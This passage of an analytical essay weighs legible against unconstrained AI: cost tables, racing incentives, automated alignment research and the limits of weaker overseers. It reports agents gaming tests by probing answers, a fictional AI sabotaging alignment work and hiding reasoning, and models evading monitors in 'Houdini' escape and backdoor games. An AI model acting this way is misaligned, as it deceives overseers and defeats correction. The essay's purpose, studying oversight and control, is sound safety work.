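The forgone value is what the stronger system would have added over the legible one on the task, such as a better design or a faster answer. In the table, one or two numbers change at a time.

| Case | Extra cost + forgone value | Harm avoided, operator's share | Operator's better choice |
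|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $9 | $50 | Legible |
| Operator bears a tenth of the harm | $9 | $5 | Unconstrained |
| Stronger system adds $45 of value | $54 | $50 | Unconstrained |
| Legible system costs $100 | $99 | $50 | Unconstrained |
| Legible system costs $100, harm is $10 million | $99 | $500 | Legible |

If the stronger system adds more than $41 of value per task, the operator should choose it even when the operator bears all the harm. But legible AI can still be worth using at a very high cost multiple if the task is cheap compared with the damage a failure would do. Gooen expects that if someone sold more robust AI agents today at a hundred times the usual price, customers would use them for some of their most important work without any rule requiring it.

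### Who bears the harm

In the original example, the legible system is worth its extra $9 to the operator only if the operator bears at least 18% of the harm. Many operators would bear less. A company with assets of $100,000 can't pay for $1 million of damage, so it bears at most a tenth of the harm whatever a court decides. It would choose the unconstrained system and save $4 per task, although the legible system would leave everyone together $41 better off.

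The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a market failure. Many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Liability law can make the operator bear more of the loss, but only for harms that someone can trace.

Raising that share may still not be enough if the operator is racing a competitor. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies that each choose how much computing power to devote to making their systems more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stood to gain, but each considers only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. Each also hopes to win commercial leadership by arriving first. In the model, the racing companies get through the most dangerous period of development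 in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%.

Gan then removes the two incentives one at a time to measure each one's contribution. The result depends on which goes first, so Gan averages over both orders. The contest for leadership explains 65% of the difference in the probability of catastrophe if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%. These numbers come from a scenario, not from data, and the model is about speed, not legibility. But a company choosing between two AI systems faces similar incentives. If the stronger system would help it beat a rival, that advantage is part of the value it forgoes by choosing the legible one, even if it has to pay for all the harm it causes.

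### When the legible system fails more often

The example assumes that the legible system has the lower failure rate, which may be wrong. For a task to end in harm, the system has to make an error and nobody must catch it in time:

failure probability = (error rate) × (share of errors that nobody catches)

A stronger system will probably make fewer honest mistakes, but people can catch a legible system's mistakes more easily. Suppose the stronger, unconstrained system errs once in 1,000 tasks and overseers catch 90% of its errors, while the legible system errs twice as often and overseers catch 97.5%. The uncaught errors give the failure rates in the example, 1 in 10,000 for the unconstrained system and 1 in 20,000 for the legible one.

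Now suppose a new unconstrained system errs once in 2,500 tasks. If overseers still catch 90% of its errors, it fails once in 25,000 tasks, less often than the legible system. For each task, the operator of the legible system then pays $9 more and causes $10 more expected harm. The failure term in the inequality has changed sign, so an operator who bears a larger share of the harm has more reason to choose the unconstrained system.

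How quickly that happens depends on whether failures become rarer as systems get stronger. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, running each task five times. In customer service, the newest models broke rules much less often, though they still sometimes charged or refunded the wrong amount. But overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and how well a model's confidence predicts its success, rose only slightly over the two years. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to do a task and so varies more between attempts. A buyer therefore can't assume that failures become rarer as fast as capability rises.

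Errors may also become harder to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems trained on human supervision will make errors resembling those that humans miss, and that reviewers will miss more when they have to check large amounts of AI-generated work quickly. A second AI checker may help less over time. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, so the checker is more likely to share the mistake. If overseers caught only 75% of the new system's errors instead of 90%, its failure rate would return to 1 in 10,000 and the legible system would again be worth its price.

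Making a system easier to check helps only if someone has time to check it. Rabanser and colleagues note that although AI coding assistants are not fully reliable, people have widely adopted them because a human reviews the code before it takes effect. An unattended agent's actions get no such review. If a system acts within a second, legibility has to reduce failures earlier, when engineers inspect the system and fix the problems they find.

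An operator will rarely know either system's failure rate precisely. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000 would take nearly half a million tasks with each system. Even that many tasks would reveal little about faults that appear only in unfamiliar conditions, so the comparison would miss part of the benefit of understanding how a system works.

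### Constraints that cost a job almost nothing

The forgone value can be close to zero even for a severe constraint, if the constraint removes something the job doesn't need. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023), a blog post, argues that people too often treat capability as a single quantity. For example, training a language model to follow instructions greatly narrows the range of text it will produce, but this is what makes it useful to most customers. In the post's more extreme example, nobody today would pay extra for an AI that can plan billions of years ahead, so limiting how far ahead it plans should reduce its value very little.

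One reader of the post asked what progress anyone had made towards imposing such a limit, and another suggested making the AI heavily discount future rewards. Others doubted that the limit would make the AI safe, since even an AI with a three-month plan might treat people as a threat to that plan. The most important objection for competition is that longer planning is valuable all the way from minutes to years, so developers would have a reason to keep extending it even if they had no use for a plan lasting a billion years. A limit of an hour would rule out a lot of profitable work, though a limit of a century might rule out none.

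Legibility is a less clear case than the billion-year plan. Nobody wants an opaque AI for its own sake, but customers want abilities that may be available only in opaque systems. We have to decide for each job whether it needs those abilities.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, offers a mathematical reason why the cost should differ between jobs. The theory assumes that a model represents safety and each of its abilities as directions in the space of its internal activity. If α is the angle between the safety direction and the direction for some task, the tax rate for that task is

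τ = cos² α

At 90 degrees the rate is zero, so a developer can make the model safer without affecting its performance on the task. At 60 degrees the rate is 0.25, and at 0 degrees it is 1, so any gain in safety reduces ability somewhat. Young also predicts that some of the overlap comes from crowding too many concepts into a small model and will shrink as models grow, while the rest comes from the structure of the data and will remain.

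The theory fits an earlier result in which safety training lowered scores by less than 1% on most tests but by up to 2.67% on mathematics and coding. Young doesn't count this as evidence, because other theories would fit the result too. The theory deals with small shifts in a model's internal activity, such as those that make it refuse harmful requests. Rebuilding a network so that people can understand it is a much larger change and may not affect scores in the same way.

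For some jobs, an operator may be able to avoid losing value by leaving the strong system unchanged and adding a second one. The model that showed a legibility tax in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues had to solve problems and also make its solutions easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) instead keeps the solver fixed and trains a translator model to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check. The solutions became more legible without losing accuracy, though no one has yet measured the improvement with human readers. This could be enough for a job that needs answers people can check, but it wouldn't help an operator who needs to understand the solver itself.

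### What happens as the gap grows

Unconstrained systems will keep improving, so a legible system that is worth its price today may not be in two years. How much this matters depends on the role. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguished competing on performance, cost and date, and pointed out that a system can do well on one and badly on another.

In a fixed-standard role, meeting a set level of performance is enough, however strong other systems become. For example, once a railway signalling system reliably keeps trains apart, a more intelligent system adds little, so the value forgone by using the legible system stays near zero as the capability gap widens. Falling computing prices may even shrink its extra cost. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes a similar class of "once-and-done" safety problems, such as protecting buildings from fire with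 fire-resistant materials, which also work for much larger buildings.

But a role's standard stays fixed only while the people in charge agree that it is good enough. If an unconstrained controller could safely run twice as many trains on the same track, the railway would have a reason to want it, and the forgone value might soon exceed the $41 in the example.

In an opponent role, the system must keep up with another system that it watches or defends against. Cotton-Barratt's example of an "ongoing" problem is computer security, where technology keeps creating new ways to attack. A growing gap raises the legible system's failure rate. Suppose attackers improve until they beat the legible guard twice as often, while an unconstrained guard keeps pace with them. Both guards now fail once in 10,000 tasks, so the operator is paying an extra $9 without getting fewer failures. If the legible guard's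 failure rate doubles again, it causes $100 more expected harm per task than the unconstrained one. The operator might prevent this by giving the legible guard more computing power, but the cost multiple would then keep rising with the gap.

In a role with a deadline, a system's output is useful only if it arrives before some other development. Kokotajlo imagines a race in which the first AI to reach a certain level improves so quickly that its owners gain control of the future. A project would lose that race if its system took 100 days longer to build, even if the system were twice as capable and half the price. Leike similarly thought that in alignment research, ten or even a hundred times the cost might be acceptable, but delay would still matter.

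A legible system can therefore seem competitive in a role with a deadline until shortly before it stops being so. Suppose a job takes an unconstrained system six months and a legible one twelve, and the results are needed within eighteen months. Both systems finish in time, and the legible one may well be the better choice. If faster progress elsewhere brings the deadline forward to ten months, the legible system's results will arrive too late to be useful, even though its cost and failure rate haven't changed. Spending more would help only if the operator could divide the work among many copies of the system, but some research has to be done in sequence.

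Many jobs combine these demands. An electric grid controller has to meet a fixed standard when it deals with weather and worn-out equipment, but it also has to keep up with an opponent if hackers attack the grid. A legible controller could keep meeting the fixed standard for decades but fall behind the hackers within a year. The operator might then keep the legible controller and use a different system to defend it.

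## Can legible systems do alignment research fast enough to matter?

Alignment research is probably the job that people most often suggest for a trusted but weaker AI, because its results could make every other role easier to reserve. A legible researcher might discover a cheaper way to make AI legible that every later system could use, whereas a legible railway signalling system only helps the railway it runs on. Cutting the cost multiple from a hundred to ten, for example, would let people reserve eleven times as much work for the same rise in total spending.

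In alignment research, delay may be a bigger problem than cost, as Leike thought. A method for controlling a system is much less useful if it arrives after someone has released that system, so a legible AI researcher has to be fast as well as trustworthy.

### The alignment MVP

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems do the work of AI development, so each generation helps to build a stronger one. In the safety loop, people use AI systems they can safely work with to get better at handling stronger ones. Carlsmith worries most that the capabilities loop will speed up while safety work still depends on slow, scarce human labor. If AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast, a step that used to take two years takes about ten weeks, which is too short for safety researchers who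 need the full two years to prepare for it.

His proposed solution is an "alignment MVP", a term he takes from a 2022 essay by Leike. MVP stands for minimum viable product, which in the software industry means the first version that is good enough to use. An alignment MVP is AI labour that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

Carlsmith compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. People could do all the research themselves, or they could first build an alignment MVP, an AI that can do alignment research, and work with it. Building the MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since the superintelligence could do alignment research too. Anyone who could complete the first route could therefore complete the second, but people who can build the MVP might need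 its help with the rest. Even if both routes are open, he expects the second to be faster, because a lab can run many copies of the MVP at high speed.

Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP from a "hand-off", after which humans play no meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. Before a hand-off, people could let automated research run and step in only when they found a problem. A legible system could help them find those problems.

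The MVP doesn't have to be legible for the argument to work, though. Carlsmith treats transparency as one source of trust and the study of AI behaviour as another. He also lists failures that legibility does little to prevent, such as devoting too little computing power to the research or running out of time even with a working MVP. For that reason, he still considers restraint in frontier development very important.

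### How people check research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement improved. For example, a lab can measure how often a model flatters its users and try to lower that rate.

In what he calls normal science, people also ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the data, and what the explanation predicts. These questions require judgement, but further experiments can correct a bad judgement. He counts mathematics as normal science because mathematicians can reliably check each other's proofs. Much alignment research is also of this kind, and it has an advantage over biology or physics because researchers can look inside the models they study and repeat experiments at computer speed.

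Experiments and proofs can't settle conceptual research in time, so people have to judge it by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples outside AI are philosophy and futurism, where experts have long disagreed. In alignment, this kind of work includes identifying new ways for AI to go wrong, judging an approach that nobody can test yet, and combining the evidence about a model into an overall case that it is safe. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't belong in this category because physicists could test its predictions.

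Carlsmith would automate the empirical work first and use it to get better at checking conceptual work. For example, a lab could give an AI assistant to physicists who don't know string theory and see whether they can reproduce recent results that weren't in its training data. It could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people catch more of them with AI help. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't take major conceptual advances, though he assumes building a safe superintelligence will.

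### Where a legible researcher has an advantage

If a lab can score a new training method on test data that the AI researcher has never seen, it doesn't much matter how the AI came up with the method. The lab still needs protection against cheating, but beyond that, a legible AI adds little. Conceptual work has no such score, so people have to rely more on knowing how the AI produced it.

Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and uses the example of a detective hearing Bob's alibi to show how they combine. The detective believes Bob partly because his story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Researchers usually have good reason to think a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work. They have less reason to think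 so of an AI that was rewarded in training for pleasing its reviewers. Carlsmith argues that if people could tell what an AI was trying to do, they would have strong evidence that it was doing its best, even when they couldn't evaluate the result.

Legibility could also help people combine evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes ten AI-written papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). All ten might depend on the same assumption about how such models work. As an invented example, suppose each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. Someone who started with even odds would then put the chance of scheming at about 1 in 59,000.

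Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, and that all ten papers would then be reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of getting ten reassuring papers is then about 10% if the model is scheming and about 41% if it is safe, so the chance of scheming is now about one in five. A reader who can follow the AI's reasoning might notice that it relied on the same assumption ten times, but someone who sees only the finished papers may miss this, since papers often don't state their framework.

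The mistake is also hard to correct. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon it. Alignment researchers who wrongly conclude that a model is safe may find out only after its release.

Readable reasoning can reveal that an AI dropped an inconvenient objection or chose an argument because the reviewer would like it. It helps much less with honest mistakes that the reader would also make, and in conceptual work careful people often disagree even after reading each other's arguments in full. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* also warns that solutions for superintelligence may rest on ideas so alien that people can't evaluate the arguments. A system limited to human concepts wouldn't produce those arguments, but it also wouldn't find a solution if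 the only one depends on such ideas.

### Microscope AI and STEM AI

Two designs that Hubinger assessed in 2020 show that the details of a constraint can decide whether a system is useful for alignment research. In one, microscope AI, developers train a model only to predict some body of data and never have it act. They use transparency tools to check that it isn't searching for ways to reach a goal, then study what it has learned and use that knowledge in their own decisions.

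Hubinger expected the training to be competitive, because predictive models already worked well, but didn't know how much work it would take to extract their knowledge. The design's usefulness depends on how many decisions people need to make. It can't supply fine motor control or help with small decisions so numerous that hiring a human for each would cost too much. But if people mainly want advanced AI for a few large decisions, such as how to run a company or which AI research to pursue, a human can make each one, and a better-informed human may be enough.

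Alignment research involves some high-stakes decisions, such as which direction to fund and whether a model is safe to release, and these tend to be conceptual. It involves far more small decisions about code and experiments, which microscope AI would leave to people or other AI systems. A lab might therefore use microscope AI to choose research directions and unconstrained agents to run experiments whose results the lab can test.

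However, the check that microscope AI relies on may be impossible to define. To say what action would be best for a certain person, a model probably has to search for good actions. Hubinger was unsure whether anyone could separate pure prediction from this kind of optimisation. The question also matters for Yoshua Bengio's later proposal for a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without acting.

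In STEM AI, developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to make sure its reasoning stays within those subjects. A model with no knowledge of people should be much worse at tricking them. It could still be very valuable, since curing a major disease or designing new materials requires little knowledge of human psychology.

But a STEM AI can't do alignment research, because its safety depends on never thinking about humans, and aligning an AI with human wishes requires doing so. Of the 11 proposals Hubinger reviewed, this was the only one with that defect. It could make things worse, because its inventions might help people build more powerful AI without helping them align it. Hubinger suggests using it to develop technologies that could help with alignment indirectly, such as whole brain emulation, which would run a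 copy of a human brain on a computer. Carlsmith lists the same technology as an alternative to automated alignment research, since an emulated researcher would start out with human values.

### The lead that *AI 2027* assumes

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025, includes an ending in which OpenBrain, an invented American company, returns to readable AI in the middle of a race. OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 that makes AI research 70 times as fast. Agent-4 does much of its thinking in internal numbers that people can't read, and the company's researchers have circumstantial evidence that it is sabotaging their alignment work. DeepCent, an invented Chinese rival, is two months behind. In one ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and a successor eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess, and OpenBrain returns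 to readable AI.

The researchers then find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, and they build Safer-1, which has to think in English. They don't train its thoughts to look good. They have software reword the text so that Safer-1 can't hide messages in its phrasing, and on large tasks they use separate copies to make, explain and carry out the plans. Safer-1 makes research only 20 times faster. It is still misaligned, but its overseers would notice any substantial plot in its chain of thought.

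*OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, a post on LessWrong, describes how the team also uses Safer-1's readability to check whether its training works. The team tries different training environments and reads the model's reasoning to see which of the intended goals took hold. This leads to Safer-2, which is readable, aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 had been a few months earlier. The next model, Safer-3, has a more powerful design that humans can't follow, so the team relies on Safer-2 to oversee it.

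OpenBrain loses its whole lead by building Safer-1. It spends October 2027 training this model, which is weaker than the one it already had, and by December its systems and its rival's are about equal. Safer-1 therefore fails Hubinger's test of training competitiveness.

OpenBrain recovers because the American government intervenes. The government effectively closes the AI projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's supply rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25% and later 40%. By February 2028, OpenBrain's Safer-3 multiplies the pace of research by 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's system. The ending therefore depends on OpenBrain having a two-month lead to give up and five times DeepCent's computing power to regain it. A lab with a two-week lead,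 or one whose rival had as many chips, would be in a much worse position.

OpenBrain also needs Agent-4's help to train Safer-1, because research has become too fast for unassisted humans to keep up. Legible systems do the leading work for only about three months, from November 2027 until Safer-3 arrives. By April, researchers are relying on a safety case written mostly by AI systems, and they disagree about whether those systems are aligned. The scenario describes its speed-up figures as "highly uncertain estimates", and one of its appendices is titled "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation".

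### Too weak to help?

Sceptics doubt that a system like Safer-1 could exist, because they think an AI weak enough for people to follow would be too weak to solve the problem. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* makes a numerical version of this argument using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In autumn 2025, the longest time horizon was a little over two hours.

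The post estimates that a superhuman programmer would need a horizon of about 800 hours. If reinforcement learning can extend a model's horizon by at most a factor of 20, pretraining has to produce a model with a horizon of at least 40 hours. The post calculates that this would take more text than anyone could collect, and concludes that AI that reasons in readable text is unlikely to reach that level. If so, the first superhuman programmers would have some other design, and people might be unable to read their reasoning.

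These trend lines end in October 2025, and progress since then makes the ceiling doubtful. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on a revised set of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 88%. The prediction about design has held up better, since reportedly little of Astra's reasoning appears in its text.

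The objection doesn't depend on the arithmetic. If the minimum ability an AI needs to contribute to alignment research is above the maximum at which people can still follow it, no legible system can do the job. Carlsmith's target gives some reason to think the minimum is not that high, because an alignment MVP only has to match the best human experts, whose colleagues can usually follow their work. The comparison is imperfect, because people can follow an expert's finished argument without following the intuition that led to it.

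An AI can also help without being an MVP. A researcher replying to *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum post about Leike's proposal, said weak AI systems that improve alignment are a significant part of the case for optimism. The researcher also said there were "tons of ways" that delegating the work could fail, and rated getting good research out of early AI systems about as important as humans doing the research themselves.

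Another worry is that some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time, whoever does them. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for this point. The post also expresses doubt that AI research assistants would do more for alignment than for capabilities.

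A standard formula from computing shows how a bottleneck like this affects the choice between a legible and an unconstrained researcher. If a share s of the work can't go faster and AI does the rest a times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/a)

The table uses the multiples of 20 and 70 from *AI 2027* and applies them only to the part of the work that AI can speed up.

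| Share of the work that can't go faster | Overall speed-up, legible (a = 20) | Overall speed-up, unconstrained (a = 70) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 70 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 15.7 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 4.7 |

If AI can speed up all of the research, the unconstrained system finishes in less than a third of the time the legible one takes. If a fifth of the work has to run at its old pace, the unconstrained system finishes only about 12% sooner, and a lab might gladly wait that much longer for research it can trust. But that bottleneck slows alignment research whichever system the lab uses, so capabilities research pulls ahead if it has fewer such bottlenecks.

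### What automated researchers have done so far

AI systems can already do some alignment research better than the humans they have been compared with. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles human supervision of a smarter AI. A weak model labels training examples, making mistakes, and a strong model has to learn as much as it can from those labels. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

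PGR = (score with the method − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made results on coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's own production training, it improved results by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

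The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. They discovered the right answers to test questions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On mathematics problems, one agent ignored the weak teacher and always picked the most common answer, which was usually correct. Anthropic stresses that the team chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, because it has a single objective measure of success.

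*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten faults, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods for a small model. All ten winning methods also reduced the fault on a test the agents had never seen. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

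An early experiment in the same paper tests whether a weaker system can help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten faults in an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it brought that version to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. That is a good sign for limited AI helpers, at least with faults people can measure. However, the two models were very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general capability index, and the unfinished version had already had some alignment training.

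These systems were all general-purpose Claude models, not designed to be legible. But Chen and colleagues did make their agents' output legible. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it, and a second AI rejected the method if the code didn't match the paper. Afterwards, a monitor searched the agents' records, including their chains of thought, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of those cases, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance.

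Wen and colleagues report that people could still understand the agents' ideas, and that understanding and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect the ideas to become harder to understand and check if developers keep rewarding agents only for results, and suggest adding "legibility training". One of their findings hints that stricter control could make agents less effective. The agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps that seemed sensible to humans, because they could no longer run a small test first when an idea was uncertain.

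On price alone, a legible AI researcher could cost substantially more than current agents and still be competitive. Chen and colleagues estimate that one of their agents costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 they paid their human researchers. A legible agent would cost $40 an hour if it were ten times as expensive, and $400 if it were a hundred times as expensive. Even at a hundred times the price, Wen and colleagues' whole project would cost only $1.8 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

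Falling behind in ability could be a bigger problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that experts rejected both papers that an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 produced in a study of open problems. On another test of scientific work, Opus 4.8 scored 10%, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. A legible system only one or two generations behind might therefore be unable to do most of the research that the best systems can.

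How much this affects the speed of research depends on how long the experiments take. Chen and colleagues' agents trained each model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, so they could try hundreds of ideas. More dangerous faults may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A legible AI researcher that thinks more slowly than its rivals would fall behind less in these long experiments, because every researcher would spend most of the project waiting for results.

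## Can a legible system oversee a stronger one it does not fully understand?

A lab that leaves its research to stronger, unconstrained systems could still use a legible one to check what they do. Checking seems easier than doing the research, because an overseer only has to recognise a harmful action, not think of a good one. But oversight is an opponent role, so a legible overseer has to keep up as the systems it watches get stronger.

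### What an overseer can miss

Suppose an AI designs a new coating for water pipes, and the design passes a legible overseer's checks for known toxins, cost and durability. The coating is still dangerous because of a slow reaction that chemists have no concept for. As in the SmartVault, where a reassuring video could hide a theft, the stronger system may represent the danger internally while the overseer has no way to express it.

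Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, offers a way to divide such failures into parts. Xu scores a monitor by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of violations it blocks and the share of innocent cases it approves. Guessing gets 50%. For a monitor that sees only the record of what a system did,

best possible balanced accuracy = ½ + ½D

where D measures how much the records of violations differ from the records of innocent behaviour. If the two look exactly alike, D is 0 and no monitor can beat guessing. If no record could come from both, D is 1 and a perfect monitor is possible.

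A monitor limited to certain concepts has a lower maximum score, because D shrinks to the largest difference it can detect with those concepts. Suppose, for example, that D is 0.9 for the full record but only 0.4 in human concepts, and a legible overseer scores 65%. The best possible monitor would score 95%, and the best one limited to human concepts would score 70%. The overseer therefore loses 5 points because the record lacks information, 25 because the overseer lacks concepts, and 5 because it fails to use what it can see. More computing power could recover only the last 5. Recovering the 25 would require concepts that people don't have, and an overseer that used them would no longer be legible.

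Nobody has measured how large the middle loss would be for a superhuman plan. Xu's experiment tested an ordinary data leak. Nine language models read a customer's request and a service's reply, and had to decide whether the reply contained another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was the wrong kind of data, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program that compared the reply with a list of valid values scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. The more capable models did no better, though nine is a small sample. When Xu told the models what to check, their average rose from 59% to 84%.

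In the hardest version, the leaked value looked just like the customer's own, so a single record couldn't reveal the leak. Xu then ran the same request again with the other customers' data changed. Monitors given both runs and a rule for comparing them reached 90%, while monitors that had to imagine the second run stayed at 50.4%.

These results are encouraging for weak overseers, since better evidence and an explicit procedure helped far more than general ability seemed to. But someone has to know what to compare. A rule that compared only the requested item caught nearly all the leaks in that item but missed 98.6% of those elsewhere in the reply. A rule that compared everything caught about 90% of the leaks elsewhere, but it also flagged 76% of the clean replies. The strongest models Xu tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind today's, so newer monitors may use the evidence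 better. The ceilings would not change, because they don't depend on the monitor's ability.

### How oversight changes with the gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how an overseer's success depends on the difference in strength between it and the system it oversees. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight, and the researchers recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini.

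They turned the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If the Guard's score is G and the Houdini's is H,

Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Each model has one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini. A Guard has a 50% chance of beating a Houdini with the same score, and wins about one game in eleven when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues compared these scores with each model's general Elo, which comes from a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

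General ability doesn't translate into skill at the same rate in every game. The model in the paper assumes that skill stays flat until a player is able enough to play at all, then rises linearly with general ability, and goes flat again once the player has nothing left to learn. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini are evenly matched, and the Houdini's general Elo then rises by 400 points. The Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24% if each general point adds half a point of skill, but stays at 50% if the extra general ability adds no skill.

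The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 general points stronger than the first Guard.

| Game | The Guard's job | Whose skill rises faster with general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy among the players | Guard's | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard's | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a planted flaw | Houdini's | 10.0% |
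| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | Guard's | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The other three games have much lower figures, but a random player almost never wins them.

In Debate and Wargames, the Houdini's skill hardly changed with its general ability. The poor result in Wargames is therefore probably due less to the 400-point gap than to how hard the game was for a Guard of that strength. If so, a legible overseer that stayed 400 points behind could do better as both systems improved. Backdoor Code is more worrying because the Houdini gains more from general ability there, although the flaws planted by stronger models were only more likely to work, not harder to spot.

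None of the Guards was legible by design, so these figures show the effect of being weaker, not of being limited to human concepts. The figures are also estimates from fitted lines, not observed rates, and the models misbehaved only because the researchers told them to. With those reservations, the success rates are very low for a safety system. Engels and colleagues compare them with the US standard for nuclear reactors, which allows core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

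The estimates already include the benefit of nested oversight, in which a trusted Guard oversees a slightly stronger system, which then becomes the Guard for the next one. Every step has to succeed, but the gap in ability at each step is smaller. Suppose a Guard beats an equally able Houdini ten times in eleven, each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for either player, and the target is 800 points stronger than the first Guard.

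| Number of steps | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 8 | 27% |

Four steps work best here, but the last Guard is only 200 points weaker than the target. If people reserve oversight for legible systems, every Guard in the chain has to be legible, including the last one, which is almost as strong as the system they couldn't make legible. The alternative is to let an unconstrained system join the chain once it has passed inspection, but then oversight is no longer reserved for legible systems.

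The risk of failure also accumulates if a lab has to repeat the process. Even if each new system had only a 1% chance of slipping past its overseers, a lab that released one every month would have about an even chance of at least one failure within six years.

A later experiment, *Interactive Monitoring* (2026), found that a monitor less capable than the AI agent it oversees can still reduce how often the agent completes a side task as well as its assigned one. The monitor questioned the agent about its observed behaviour while the agent worked. Compared with a condition in which agents merely expected oversight, intensive questioning cut side-task completion by 13.3 percentage points when the monitor was less capable than the agent and by 27.2 points when it was more capable. Weaker monitors reduced it in all six pairings. The difference between the two reductions is suggestive at best,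 because the margins of error overlap and the monitors asked different questions at different rates. The paper doesn't attribute the difference to the capability gap.

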